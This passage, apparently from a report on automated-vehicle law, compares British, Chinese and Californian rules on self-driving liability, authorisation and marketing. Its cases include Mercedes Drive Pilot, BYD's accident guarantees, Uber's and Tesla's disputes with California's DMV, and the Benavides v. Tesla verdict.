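None of these provisions gives an injured pedestrian a simple claim for compensation. For that she relies on the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, whose liability rules have been in force since April 2021. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* explains that traditional motor insurance covers damage caused by the driver's fault, whereas an accident involving an automated vehicle is more likely to result from a fault in the vehicle. Without a new rule, the pedestrian might have had to sue a manufacturer over its software, because the insurer could have denied liability on the ground that its customer was not at fault.

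Under section 2 of the 2018 Act, the insurer is liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. An injured pedestrian has to show only that the car at least partly caused the accident and that it was driving itself, meaning that no individual was controlling it or needed to monitor it. She doesn't have to show that anybody was careless or that anything was defective. The person in the driver's seat can also claim for her own injuries.

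If the pedestrian was partly to blame, the insurer pays her correspondingly less. It can then recover what it paid from anyone else who was liable to her for the accident, such as the manufacturer. In effect, the insurer takes over the difficult lawsuit, with more money, more patience and better access to engineers than she has.

The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when that wasn't appropriate. A policy can also exclude her injuries if she made forbidden changes to the software, or failed to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, but if the policy allows it, the insurer may then seek to recover the money from an owner who skipped the update.

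Under the 2018 Act, the insurer can recover its payout from the manufacturer, or anyone else, only by proving that they would have been liable to the victim anyway, under negligence or product liability. The Law Commissions identified problems with how British product liability law treats software, but they didn't consider solving them essential to introducing automated vehicles. If the insurer can't recover, it bears the loss and eventually passes it on to car owners through their premiums, even though the company on the register answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

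The minister's power to order compensation could close some of that gap. The law firm CMS's note *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* treats these orders and the insurer's liability as the two ways of meeting claims from other road users. But the minister decides whether to issue an order, and the pedestrian has no right to one.

### Words a company can't use

The 2024 Act contains two marketing offences. Section 78 lets ministers reserve words, symbols or marks for authorised vehicles, and makes it an offence for a business to use one to promote an unauthorised vehicle to the public. Section 79 applies even if a business avoids the reserved words, provided its communications are likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The maximum penalty for either offence is two years in prison, and company directors can be personally liable.

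For the second offence, a court must assume that a car without authorisation can't travel autonomously, safely and legally in Britain. A manufacturer that advertised such a car as able to drive while the owner read a novel couldn't defend itself by proving that the car could do so. It could argue only that it had taken all reasonable precautions against confusing people, or that it fell within a narrow exception for businesses repeating another firm's words.

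For marketing purposes, then, "self-driving" is a legal status rather than a description of what a car can do. A company that wants to market a car as self-driving must obtain authorisation and take on the duties of a self-driving entity. The Law Commissions recommended the offences mainly for safety, since people who believe that a driver-assistance feature is self-driving may stop watching the road. The offences also prevent a company from advertising a car as self-driving while denying in the manual that it is.

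Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, as under the SAE levels, a manufacturer can sell an excellent system as one that drivers must supervise, and so never have to apply for authorisation. Such a car fails the first part of the Act's self-driving test anyway, because its maker doesn't intend it to travel without monitoring. The law therefore deters manufacturers from claiming too much autonomy, but does little to deter them from claiming too little as long as a person stays in the seat.

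### Liability or safety?

Removing the liability rules would affect the two statutes differently. Under the 2018 Act as Parliament passed it, the minister lists vehicles that can safely drive themselves, and insurers are liable for the accidents those vehicles cause. The list would remain without the insurers' liability because it is based on whether a vehicle can safely drive itself, not on who is liable.

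The 2024 Act makes capability and liability harder to separate. A vehicle could pass the self-driving test even without the rules about responsible companies, because the test concerns intention and safety. But passing doesn't make it an authorised automated vehicle. The rules must ensure that each authorisation has a company behind it, and the minister can withdraw an authorisation if the company no longer exists. If two cars are identical, including their software, but only one is backed by a company that has accepted the role, only that car can be authorised. Its user can legally stop watching the road, while the user of the other car is legally an ordinary driver and must pay attention.

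So a car must first be safe to enter the category, and then a company must take responsibility for it. A company's promise to pay for accidents doesn't qualify a dangerous car. This also answers most of the circularity objection. A judge can find out which category a car is in without deciding who is responsible, because the minister has already decided both and published the company's name.

However, the responsibility that defines the category is narrower than liability in the usual sense. The company must answer to a regulator, but nothing in the 2024 Act makes it automatically liable for damages. An insurer pays first, under a different statute. Britain is therefore a better precedent for defining a tier by who must keep the system safe and face sanctions if it isn't than for defining one by who pays.

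The Act also relies heavily on its safety test, which requires a minister, inspectors and an agreed idea of good driving. Britain has centuries of traffic law and a driving test to build on, yet it has taken more than two years since the Act passed to produce a draft of the principles.

### What is in force, and what has happened

As of June 2026, ministers had not brought into force the provisions on authorisation, self-driving entities, licensed operators or the user-in-charge's immunity, nor the offence of confusing drivers about a car's abilities. The power to reserve words such as "self-driving" had been in force since January, but only for specified purposes. Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare in September, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

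The minister can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a Statement of Safety Principles. The government published a draft with ten principles in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The accompanying press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), invited comments until 9 September. Several of the principles are ones human drivers already learn, such as obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and adjusting to the weather. Others apply mainly to machines, such as operating only within the limits of the system's design.

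The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. The government argues that a higher standard would have no agreed definition, go beyond proposed international rules, and delay the benefits. When an earlier government consulted on the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The consultation paper rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the principles but calls for clear definitions and objective metrics. Without them, two officials could disagree about whether a car that hesitates at a roundabout is driving carefully or incompetently.

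The draft leaves out the handover to a user-in-charge, which the government will cover in other rules. The government will consult separately on the authorisation process. These two parts matter most for deciding who is responsible at a given moment.

One part of the 2024 Act came into force on 15 May 2026. It lets the government issue permits that exempt automated passenger services from ordinary taxi and bus licensing. The local licensing authority must consent to a permit for a service resembling a taxi. A permit doesn't authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and it can cover vehicles still on trial, so a driverless taxi could carry passengers before any car in Britain is legally self-driving.

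London's first commercial service operates under minicab licensing instead of this route. Uber and Wayve, a British company that develops driving software, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Transport for London (TfL) licensed the cars as private hire vehicles (minicabs). A licensed driver must therefore sit in the driver's seat, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives. The Associated Press calls it a robotaxi service in the headline of *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more self-driving vehicles* (2026), but no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process.

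Uber and Wayve couldn't have taken on the duties of a self-driving entity in September, because there was no way yet to become one. Their case therefore doesn't prove that companies avoid responsibility when they can leave it with a driver. *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) attributes the wider delay to infighting at TfL, technical problems and a power struggle at City Hall. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that TfL has promised guidance on when it will consent to permits but hasn't given a publication date.

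There is little evidence yet about the effects of the British scheme. Nobody knows how often insurers will recover from manufacturers, how strictly ministers will treat traffic infractions, or whether the prospect of being named on a register will lead companies to build safer cars or to keep a driver in the seat. The safety figures in the consultation paper come from Waymo's driverless cars in the United States, which had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The London Assembly committee doubts that such results will carry over to London's streets. Even if they do, the cars operated under American liability rules, so the results can't show whether the British rules work.

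## Level 3 cars whose makers accepted responsibility

In late 2021, Mercedes-Benz became the first carmaker to win internationally valid approval for a Level 3 feature, in which the car drives and the person may look away but must take over on request. A few months later, Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes while the feature was driving. In January 2026 it dropped the feature, Drive Pilot, from its updated S-Class, and BMW and Stellantis have also retreated from Level 3. If they did so because of liability, a tier defined by liability might contain very few cars.

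### What Drive Pilot could do

Mercedes began selling cars with Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022. *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S* (Jones, 2024) reported American sales two years later. On a suitable motorway in fairly heavy traffic, the person at the wheel could switch Drive Pilot on and read a book or watch a film. It worked at up to 60 km/h until Mercedes raised the limit to 95 km/h, but only in Germany, according to Carscoops.

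The American version of Mercedes's system did less. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (2023) allowed it on designated highways in daylight at up to 40 mph, but not on city streets, in construction zones or in heavy rain. Mercedes had to show $5 million of insurance or an equivalent bond, and owners had to watch a video before Mercedes would activate the feature. Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that owners also had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year.

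Drivers had ten seconds to respond after a takeover request, according to EVMagz. The car keeps driving until the driver takes the wheel or the time runs out, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023). If the driver doesn't respond, it comes to a controlled stop with its hazard lights on, calls for help and unlocks the doors. It also checks throughout that the driver could take over, so sleeping and leaving the seat aren't allowed. Mercedes says the system won't rely on the driver to deal with an urgent hazard, which is close to the guarantee Koopman thinks a safe Level 3 feature must provide.

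Handing control back to the driver gets harder at higher speeds because the system must cover more road without help while the driver prepares to take over. In ten seconds, a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h, 260 metres at 95 km/h and 360 metres at 130 km/h.

### What Mercedes accepted

Press reports differed on what Mercedes promised in March 2022. Quick's *Mercedes accepts legal liability for Level 3 Drive Pilot system* describes the broadest promise, under which the company would be liable for any accident the system caused, whether or not the driver was paying attention. WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology* limits the promise to crashes caused by technological malfunctions. AI Business's *Mercedes to be responsible for crashes involving drive pilot system* (2022) adds an exception for a driver who "fails to comply with their duty of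 care", for instance by not taking control.

Mercedes-Benz's legal explanation, last updated in May 2024, is narrower than any of these. The company says liability "depends on the individual case". If the driver carelessly causes an accident, the driver and the car's registered keeper are liable. If a product defect caused the damage, the manufacturer may be liable, which Mercedes notes is also true of conventional cars.

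Mercedes's promise may have added little to the law. A manufacturer already has to pay when a defect in its product injures someone, and Mercedes doesn't commit on its page to paying when there is no defect. German law also makes the keeper of a car liable for most accidents regardless of fault, so an injured pedestrian would normally claim from the keeper's insurer and leave any dispute with Mercedes to the insurer. American Express, by contrast, publishes the conditions of its promise and commits to paying without proof of a defect.

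According to Quick, Mercedes hoped its promise to bear liability would help it win approval from American regulators. Mercedes was also assuring buyers that it wouldn't blame them merely for looking away, which they were paying to be able to do. But Drive Pilot was Level 3 because of how it divided the driving between car and driver, and it would have been Level 3 without the promise.

### Why supervised cars may go to more places

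The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle standards that many countries share. Its *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), or R157, covers Level 3 lane keeping. The original version, in force from January 2021, allowed it only on highways, at up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds of up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes. R157 also requires the car to switch off any film or email on its own screens when it asks the driver to take over.

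UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed but require the driver to monitor the road constantly. UNECE reasons that because these systems don't completely take over the driving task, "the responsibility remains with the driver".

R171 is much easier for governments to apply than R157 because it leaves the driver in the same legal position as before, so they have much less law to change. A car approved under R157 is little use in a country whose traffic law still requires the driver to watch the road, so each country has to change its law first. S&P Global's 2026 market review lists Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that have done so.

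Supervised systems are also easier to engineer, because one that misreads a junction can still be acceptable if the driver is likely to correct it. A Level 3 system has to get the junction right, or recognise the problem early enough to hand over to the driver. A maker can therefore offer supervised driving on city streets years before it could safely let drivers look away there, so a supervised car may be able to drive in more places than a Level 3 car.

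Critics think the rules for supervised driving now allow too much. In 2026 a UN working party adopted draft amendments extending hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. Norway's representative objected that this might bring assistance too close to automated driving, according to minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, complains in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that drivers pay less attention as systems improve, yet remain "100% legally responsible". Koopman made the same point about attention. Keeping drivers responsible suits makers that want to avoid liability.

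### Did liability cause the retreat?

The makers say they decided not to continue mostly because of cost and customer demand. Mercedes spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company didn't want to offer a system without much benefit to customers, and expected to have a more useful one in two or three years. EVMagz, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that the company concluded that cost, complexity and limited demand ruled out continuing. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that certifying a Level 3 system state by state in America was a problem.

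BMW is dropping Personal Pilot, its Level 3 feature, from the updated 7 Series. Its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there wasn't enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, though BMW would return to it if a viable business model emerged. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, paused its AutoDrive programme in August 2025. S&P Global's *Stellantis pauses AutoDrive Level 3 program amid high costs and limited demand* attributes this to cost, technological challenges and weak demand, citing a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

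Mercedes also had a supply problem. Drive Pilot's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, came from Luminar. Mercedes ended the contract because Luminar hadn't met its terms, and Luminar later went bankrupt. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, thinks this effectively stopped the system from expanding.

S&P Global gives liability a larger role. Its analysts list the shift in liability, development costs and regulatory hurdles as the main reasons for the move to supervised systems. They also say Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot stayed within narrow limits because manufacturers assume liability when Level 3 is active. However, they don't say how much liability cost any of the companies, and their account of who is liable is simpler than Mercedes's.

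Liability may not have been the deciding factor. Mercedes raised Drive Pilot's speed in Germany after promising to accept responsibility, even though faster crashes do more damage. It is also developing another Level 3 system, for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), and a driverless Level 4 system. Mercedes would be unlikely to plan for more legal exposure if it had found its existing exposure intolerable.

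The price of Level 3 systems could have been enough to end demand, regardless of liability. S&P Global puts early systems in Germany at €6,000 to €7,000, for a feature that kept switching itself off. BMW's supervised motorway assistant costs a fraction of that and allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h. Mercedes's replacement for Drive Pilot, MB.Drive Assist Pro, works on city streets.

But a carmaker has little to gain from announcing that it stopped selling a product for fear of being sued, and liability could be partly responsible for the "weak demand". If legal risk led Mercedes to restrict where Drive Pilot could work, the restrictions made it less useful, and fewer people bought it. Regulators were setting limits too, though. R157 capped speed at 60 km/h when Drive Pilot won approval, so that limit can't be attributed to Mercedes's legal caution.

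The costs of capability and liability are just as hard to separate. WardsAuto reports that turning Mercedes's new supervised system into a Level 3 system would mainly require backup steering, braking and power. A car needs those backups when nobody is watching the road, even if the owner has agreed to pay for every crash. But a company facing large claims might also buy better backups than the rules demand, and an outsider could not tell the two kinds of spending apart.

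All three withdrawn systems changed both who watches the road and who may have to pay, at the same time. The evidence supports the claim that Level 3 was a bad product at its price, but it doesn't show whether the product would have stayed on the market if drivers had kept all the liability. Data on the companies' insurance costs would help answer that, as would a car in which the driver still has to watch the road but the maker pays.

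### The maker pays, but the driver watches

In July 2025 BYD, China's best-selling maker of electric and hybrid cars, promised to cover losses from its automated parking, which it described as comparable to Level 4. The promise covered repairs, damage to other people's property and compensation for injuries when a malfunction or algorithm error was the cause, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *China's BYD takes on liability for its new Level-4 autonomous parking system* (2025). It applied only in China, and owners didn't have to claim on their insurance, according to Yicai Global (2025). Sagathevan (2025), in *BYD Brings L4 Autonomous Parking with Full Liability Guarantee*, adds that it applied when a legal proceeding found the vehicle at fault.

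In May 2026 BYD extended the promise to city driving, in which the car follows a route through traffic under the driver's supervision (BYD, 2026). For one year, BYD covers the economic losses from an accident for which the car is legally liable, if the driver was using the system according to the rules. Several other Chinese companies, including Xiaomi and NIO, offer some form of cover. *车企集体推出智驾“兜底”服务，但真能“兜”得住吗？* (周 and 周, 2026) compares the terms of BYD, Yinwang (a driving-software company that Huawei controls) and the carmaker Xpeng.

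| Company | Functions covered | Maximum payment | Duration | Owner's insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYD | Parking and city driving | No cap | Parking: life of the car; city driving: one year | Not involved |
| Yinwang | Parking, city and motorway driving | 3 to 5 million yuan | One to three years for its top package | Owner may use it or not |
| Xpeng | Parking and route-following driving | 1 million yuan | Annual subscription of 239 yuan | Pays first |

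BYD and Yinwang refuse claims if the driver was drunk or speeding, had modified the car, was using it commercially, or had switched the system on in extreme weather. They don't pay for the car's lost resale value, lost wages, traffic fines or criminal penalties. The driver has to take over promptly after a warning, but neither company defines "promptly". Xpeng covers accidents up to five seconds after the system switches off, which solves part of the handover problem.

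Owners may find the promise difficult to enforce, since the company holds the driving data and decides whether a claim is valid. 周 and 周 point out that owners can't independently read the encrypted records. The promises also don't change who is legally the driver. China's Supreme People's Court held in early 2026 that a driver who switches on an assistance system is still the driver and still responsible for safety. According to 周 and 周, the guarantees don't cover accidents serious enough to bring criminal liability, so a driver whose car kills someone could be prosecuted and also have to bear the losses.

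BYD's city system is still the closest match to the missing comparison. The driver supervises, as at Level 2, and BYD has promised to pay for accidents, except the worst ones. BYD offers this free on cheap mass-market cars, which we wouldn't expect if maker liability alone made driving automation unsellable. But by December 2026 it had done so for only about six months, and nobody outside the company knows how many claims it has paid.

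Sorting by who pays would produce a different ranking from the SAE levels. BYD's supervised city driving would rank above Drive Pilot, because BYD has made a definite promise to pay and Mercedes says liability depends on the case. This would be so even though a Drive Pilot user could read a newspaper, while a BYD driver who tried it would lose her cover and might go to prison.

### China's Level 3 permits

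China is also trying Level 3 on public roads. In December 2025 the government approved two electric cars, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand, according to Xinhua's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025). The Changan drives itself in a single lane of congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on designated roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox does so at up to 80 km/h on roads in Beijing. According to Tarantas News' *China greenlights Level 3 autonomous driving for Changan and BAIC EVs* (2025), the makers were expected to run the cars through their own ride-hailing businesses, so there would be no private owner to dispute liability. Beijing's first batch of Level 3 licence plates went to three cars, as Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025) reported.

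A draft revision of China's traffic law, introduced in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the autonomous function is active. A company claiming that the function was unrelated to the violation would have to provide evidence, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026). This resembles the British Act's approach to traffic infractions. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the provisions, told Sixth Tone that the provisions don't fully settle compensation, criminal liability or the handover. An expert quoted in Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* pointed out that the draft doesn't cover a system that disengages moments before a crash.

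Companies are still developing Level 3 cars despite the prospect of this law. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) reports that Volkswagen is testing Level 3 in Hefei and wants the technology ready by 2027. BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Testing is still far from selling cars, and these companies could yet reach the same conclusion as BMW.

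### Does accepting liability make functions narrower?

Drive Pilot and the first Chinese Level 3 cars worked in slow traffic on selected roads, and BYD first accepted responsibility for parking, where a mistake usually causes only minor damage. Having to pay for accidents may lead makers to build narrow, reliable functions. But these functions may have been narrow already, since a company would naturally make its first promise where accidents cost least. The order in which BYD made its promises fits either explanation equally well.

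City driving is a better test because it is varied and can go wrong quickly. BYD still accepted liability for it but excluded motorway driving, and 周 and 周 interpret the exclusion as a way to control costs. Yinwang covers motorways and protects itself with a cap and a paid package. Liability therefore seems to make companies limit their exposure, which they can do by contract without changing the car. They can also keep a driver at the wheel to catch the system's mistakes, which is cheaper than building a system that doesn't make them.

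The promise also changes how people use the car. China Daily's *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted-driving accidents* (2026) reports BYD's claim that use of its parking feature rose from 21% to 93% after the 2025 guarantee, with accident rates close to zero. These are the company's own figures, and the feature may have improved in the meantime. If the figures are roughly right, the guarantee made BYD responsible for many more parking manoeuvres, which gave it a stronger reason to make each one safe.

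More use is good if a parking system works, but the same confidence could be dangerous in supervised city driving, because the system still depends on the driver's attention. Ye Zhengping, an industry analyst whom 周 and 周 interviewed, thinks that drivers who hear that the maker will pay may look away, and that accidents could rise in the short term. He also worries that weaker companies may make the same promise to boost car sales, then rewrite the terms once claims arrive.

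## Tesla, Uber and the "supervised" label

BYD sells a system that drivers must supervise and offers to pay for its accidents. Uber and Tesla, by contrast, told California regulators that because a person had to watch the road, their cars weren't autonomous and the rules for autonomous vehicles didn't apply. Meanwhile, both companies were telling the public that the cars were self-driving.

### Uber refuses a permit

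In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in cars it called self-driving. California required a permit for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads, and Uber didn't have one. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told it to stop, and Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, refused.

In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski relied on the law's definition of autonomous vehicles as cars with technology that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Uber's cars needed monitoring at all times, so he concluded that they fell outside the definition. He compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches. Thousands of cars in the area had similar technology, and none needed a permit.

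In a letter to Uber quoted by Consumer Watchdog, the DMV explained that permits ensured testers had "an adequate level of financial responsibility", had trained their drivers and would report collisions. California had attached these duties to a tier it defined by capability, so by disclaiming that capability, Uber also avoided having to show that it could pay for a crash.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called Uber's reading "textually plausible but contextually untenable". In *Uber must follow California's laws*, he explained that the company was exploiting a drafting problem that California had copied from Nevada. California had written rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver on board, and those rules would apply to nothing if a watchful driver made a car non-autonomous. He later suggested solving the problem by saying that a car can be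 capable of driving unmonitored even if it can't do so safely, much as some children can drive, but not safely.

The state didn't accept Uber's argument either. Writing for California's attorney general in *Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, Neri and Tigno (2016) said the state would seek an injunction unless Uber took the cars off the road, and pointed out that 20 other companies had obtained the permit. The DMV cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber ended the San Francisco pilot after about a week. It sent the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit. Fortune (2017) reported that by March 2017 Uber was preparing to apply for the Californian permit.

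### Level 2 for the regulator

Tesla's version of the argument lasted much longer. In October 2020 the company gave a limited number of employees and customers a trial (beta) version of software that drove on city streets. The software was part of a package Tesla sold as "Full Self-Driving Capability" (FSD). Tesla's website said the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

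Tesla gave the DMV a very different description of the software. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reported a November 2020 letter listing things the beta couldn't recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. In December, Tesla told the DMV that it didn't expect changes that would "shift the responsibility" for the whole driving task to the system, according to The Deep Dive. Even the final release would therefore stay at SAE Level 2.

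In January 2021, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. DMV officials spoke to Tesla in March and wrote in a memo that, according to Tesla Autopilot engineer CJ Moore, one of Musk's tweets didn't "match engineering reality". The Business Standard's *Tesla tells regulator that full self-driving cars may not be achieved* quotes the memo.

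Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argued that the beta was Level 3 or 4 and that Tesla's choice of label let it avoid stricter supervision. Their shorter JURIST essay, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), matches Tesla's website phrase by phrase with SAE's definition of Level 4. They read "almost all circumstances" as describing an operational design domain, and "no action required" as covering both the driving and the fallback. They took "is designed to" as evidence of design intent, which decides the level under section 8.2 of J3016 even if a test driver is supervising. If Tesla expected customers to take over when something failed, the feature would drop only to Level 3, which California also treated as autonomous.

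Reclassification would have caused Tesla serious trouble. California allowed only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to test autonomous vehicles, and a designee had to be driving the manufacturer's car. By September 2021 about 2,000 people reportedly had the beta, many of them customers driving their own cars. Widen and Koopman concluded that, legally, Tesla was deploying autonomous vehicles to these customers rather than testing them. Deployment required a different permit, which Tesla didn't appear to have applied for.

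Koopman (2021), in *Is Tesla Full Self Driving Level 2, or Level 4?*, argued that a company is either selling a Level 2 feature or testing a Level 4 one. If Tesla was selling Level 2, it had no plan to remove the driver, and its advertising might interest the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing. If Tesla did plan to remove the driver, it should have told the DMV that the feature was Level 4.

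Still, Tesla had a respectable case for Level 2. According to TechYes, the DMV tried the beta in several demonstrations and consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, before agreeing with Tesla's classification. In one demonstration the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own". The wording of California's rules also helped Tesla. Smith (2021), in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, notes that the rules cited an older edition of J3016, which lacked the passage about test drivers on which Widen and Koopman relied. SAE levels also apply to features, so Tesla could argue that its city-streets software was one feature, which it meant to keep at Level 2, and that any future driverless software would be another.

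The JURIST essay suggests that Tesla chose its words to leave itself room, promising Level 2 for a "final release" that it might never issue. That reading seems a little uncharitable, because Tesla wrote that the final release would "continue to be" Level 2, which implies that the beta was already Level 2.

Smith agrees that FSD was functionally a driver-assistance system, since it needed an attentive driver to be safe. But its name expressed Tesla's aspiration to full automation, and Tesla was using selected customers to get there, while warning them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". He thinks California's testing rules should have applied for that reason. On this evidence, Level 2 fairly described what the beta could do, but not what Tesla was trying to build. Classification under J3016 depends on what the developer is trying to build, and the main evidence of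 that came from Tesla itself.

Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole". His blog post *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (Safe Autonomy, 2021) proposes that regulators treat finished products that work like cruise control as ordinary cars, and hold test platforms to a separate SAE standard for safe road testing. This would at least move the argument from what a company intends to how it runs its tests.

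### "Full Self-Driving" for the buyer

The DMV accepted Tesla's label but objected to its product names. In November 2023 it filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences over "Autopilot", "Full Self-Driving Capability" and the sentence on Tesla's website about no action being required. Tesla replied that the department had known about the names for years without objecting and that the constitutional right to free speech protected them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

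At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers added that the company had told drivers many times to supervise the car. They also argued that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, not that they could already do so, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). This is an awkward defence for a company that had classified its software as Level 2. If Tesla was selling cars that it meant to make driverless, it had something close to the design intent that Widen and Koopman described. Tesla could still reply that the later software would be a separate feature, but buyers were paying for that software.

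An administrative law judge ruled against Tesla in November 2025, and the California DMV adopted the ruling the next month. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), both names were misleading because the cars couldn't operate autonomously when Tesla advertised them, and still couldn't. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

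Tesla had already changed the other disputed name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 it kept both licences by dropping "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The same month it sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

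Even if the ruling survives, the penalty was light. Tesla, which had charged as much as $15,000 for the software, lost a product name in the DMV's case but no days of sales. Buyers who want their money back have had difficulty suing together. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californians bring class actions, because they couldn't show that every buyer had seen the disputed claim about the cars' hardware. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the court didn't decide whether the claim was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

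Not every court has objected to the names "Autopilot" and "FSD". Tesla reportedly won an appeal in Germany against a competition watchdog that had challenged both, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*. But Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, finds that developers and regulators, including Tesla, broadly agree that "self-driving" is correct only for a system whose user doesn't need to pay attention. That agreement makes it hard to argue that the term is simply vague.

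Tesla's label for regulators, which kept it out of the permit system, therefore contradicted the name that helped it sell the software to buyers. Using both would be risky under Britain's marketing offence, because a British court must assume that an unauthorised car can't drive itself.

European governments had more leverage than California because Tesla needed their approval to sell the system at all. In October 2026, Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. It had adopted the same name in China in May, according to Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD 'Tesla Assisted Driving' in China* (2026). *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) describes the change as a calculated attempt to win votes for approval across the European Union. Approval requires the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population,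 according to New Mobility News.

Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, had called the old name misleading. He backed approval after reaching an agreement with Tesla on liability and technical matters. Under the agreement, drivers remain "100 percent responsible" for driving safely, and the system may exceed the speed limit by up to 10%. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Tesla benennt nach Kritik Assistenzsystem in Europa um* (2026) adds that, according to the ministry, Tesla offered the new name. The new name matches the driver's role under UN R171 and similar rules. It is less misleading, and it will make it harder for a European driver to claim that Tesla led her to expect something else. Tesla still uses "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

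### *Benavides v. Tesla*

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows that calling a system "supervised" does not settle who is liable. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

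Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and he wasn't looking at the road. McGee had settled separately with the victims. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla was therefore held one-third at fault but liable for $243 million, almost twice the losses the jury found.

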